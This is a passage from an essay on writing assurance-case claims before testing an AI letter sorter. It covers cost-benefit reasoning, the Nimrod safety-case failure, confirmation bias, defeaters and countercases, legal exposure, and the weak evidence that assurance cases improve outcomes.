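where *c* is the cost of writing the claims, *p* is the probability that the plan has a serious gap, *q* is the probability that writing claims reveals it, *L* is the cost of the gap if it appears in use, and *F* is the cost of fixing it early. Suppose the work takes 60 hours, there is a 30% chance of a gap, and writing claims would reveal half of such gaps. The work pays if a gap costs at least 400 hours more in use than it would have cost to fix early. A wrongful eviction could easily exceed that, before counting the harm to the tenant. A tool that suggests lunch menus probably wouldn't.

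These inputs are invented, and *q* is especially hard to guess. Cases such as the document-tagging tool in the Carnegie Mellon pilots make the premise plausible, but people are more likely to study a project that went wrong than one in which a gap turned out not to matter. The premise is convincing for high-stakes uses and doubtful for trivial ones.

#### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The calculation also assumes that writing claims does no harm. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and Burr and Leslie note that sceptics cite its loss to question whether safety cases work. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the accident, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe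 anyway because of its long record.

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) warns against a "process-dependent, paper-reliant, 'box-ticking' safety culture" and advises teams to keep using and updating a case while the system is in service. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, fears that automation will worsen the problem. A team can now generate a long, coherent assurance case that none of its members understand, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it step by step. He proposes that participants in a decision each state what they understand about the system, so that others can challenge it. He describes this as work in progress.

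According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson suggested in 2011 that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. One worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Habli and colleagues, who work in this field, reject some criticisms, such as those that assume people write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible.

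Writing claims first could make this bias worse. Once the office has written "at least 95%", its staff have a target and may look for evidence that the sorter meets it. SCSC calls claims that don't yet have evidence "aspirational" and says critical review is essential to stop them becoming self-fulfilling prophecies.

Assurance 2.0 tries to counter this by making people argue against their own case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways a defeater can attack evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak, for example that the test used letters from only one caseworker. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as eviction notices found in the routine pile. They also suggest building a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. The office could ask a caseworker who had no part in buying the sorter to spend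 a week arguing that it will miss more than 5% of urgent letters.

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe their software, which lets anyone attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the case. Until someone investigates the defeater, the software treats that part as unsupported, along with everything that depends on it, up to the main claim. Anyone who dismisses the defeater has to give an argument or contrary evidence.

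This makes a recorded doubt hard to ignore, but it doesn't ensure that anyone records one. The software treats each step of the argument as sound unless a defeater indicates otherwise, so a case that nobody has seriously challenged can look as complete as one that has survived months of criticism. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to separate work. The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case believed that the aircraft was safe, so they might not have written many defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that such reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly late.

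#### Legal exposure

A manager may also worry that a tenant's lawyer will read the claims aloud at an eviction hearing, where "We accept up to ten late urgent letters a month" would sound terrible. The worry is reasonable, and a team that dismisses it will probably get vaguer claims from its managers.

Having no figure also carries risks, because the office might have to explain why it left letters unopened for three weeks without asking how many were urgent. Workado got into trouble with the FTC over a public claim that lacked suitable evidence, and writing the claim precisely before testing would have made it easier to see that the evidence didn't match. The office can improve its position by recording why it chose a limit, how the old process performed and which safeguards it added. It should also promise the public no more than its own tests support.

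A written claim does not necessarily reduce liability. The effect depends on the country, the law in question and who has a right to see the record, so the office should ask a lawyer before it writes the limits down. A choice that is better for tenants may also be worse for the manager who signs, even if someone more senior shares responsibility for the limit.

### Whether assurance cases improve outcomes

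Experts often advise planning evaluations in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a review that collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies and organised them into five parts, two of which cover design and the steps before a test begins. But the studies used "evaluation" to mean anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society, and a count of recommendations measures agreement among experts, not whether following the advice leads to better decisions.

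The evidence for assurance cases as a whole is poor. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) presented 12 uses from different fields in a report for NASA and reviewed the methods for evaluating such cases. A later review by Rinehart found seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they improve the allocation of responsibility. Habli and colleagues call this review the main research on the question, but point out that it relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. The literature contained very little systematic testing. Habli and colleagues describe reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

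They also argue that asking whether safety cases "work" is too simple, because engineers could spend the same time on something else. Some critics think detailed standards for each industry would be a better use of that time. A fair study would compare the two approaches, and the fall in British offshore accidents after the Piper Alpha inquiry doesn't provide that comparison.

Such a study would be difficult. Burr and Leslie, citing Sujan and Habli, report that meaningful statistics are hard to obtain and that industries develop safety cases in widely varying ways. As a rough illustration of the statistical problem, suppose a type of system has one serious accident per 100 years of operation, and safety cases would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 years of operation with safety cases, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies are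 also reluctant to share their data, and few would pay to assure the same system twice.

The lack of evidence doesn't show that assurance cases fail. Habli and colleagues note that few safety methods have good evidence of this kind, and that there are sensible reasons to expect some benefit. They want researchers to study how a case might change what engineers do, and to test rival explanations. For example, slowly writing a case by hand may help engineers understand their system better. If so, a team that has a model write its claims may lose most of the benefit.

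There is even less evidence that writing claims before a test improves AI systems. Shankar and colleagues studied how people form criteria, Salaudeen and colleagues offered a framework with worked examples, and Asgari and colleagues measured how checklists affect grades. None of them compared teams that wrote claims first with teams that didn't, or tracked who was harmed once systems were in use.

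For AI, though, that comparison could be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give 40 teams the same letter sorter with ten planted faults, and have half of them spend a day writing claims before they test it while the other half spend that day on extra testing. They could count how many faults each team found, and how many teams wrongly rejected a version with no faults. This would test whether a day spent on claims is more useful than another day of testing, though it would not measure harm to tenants.
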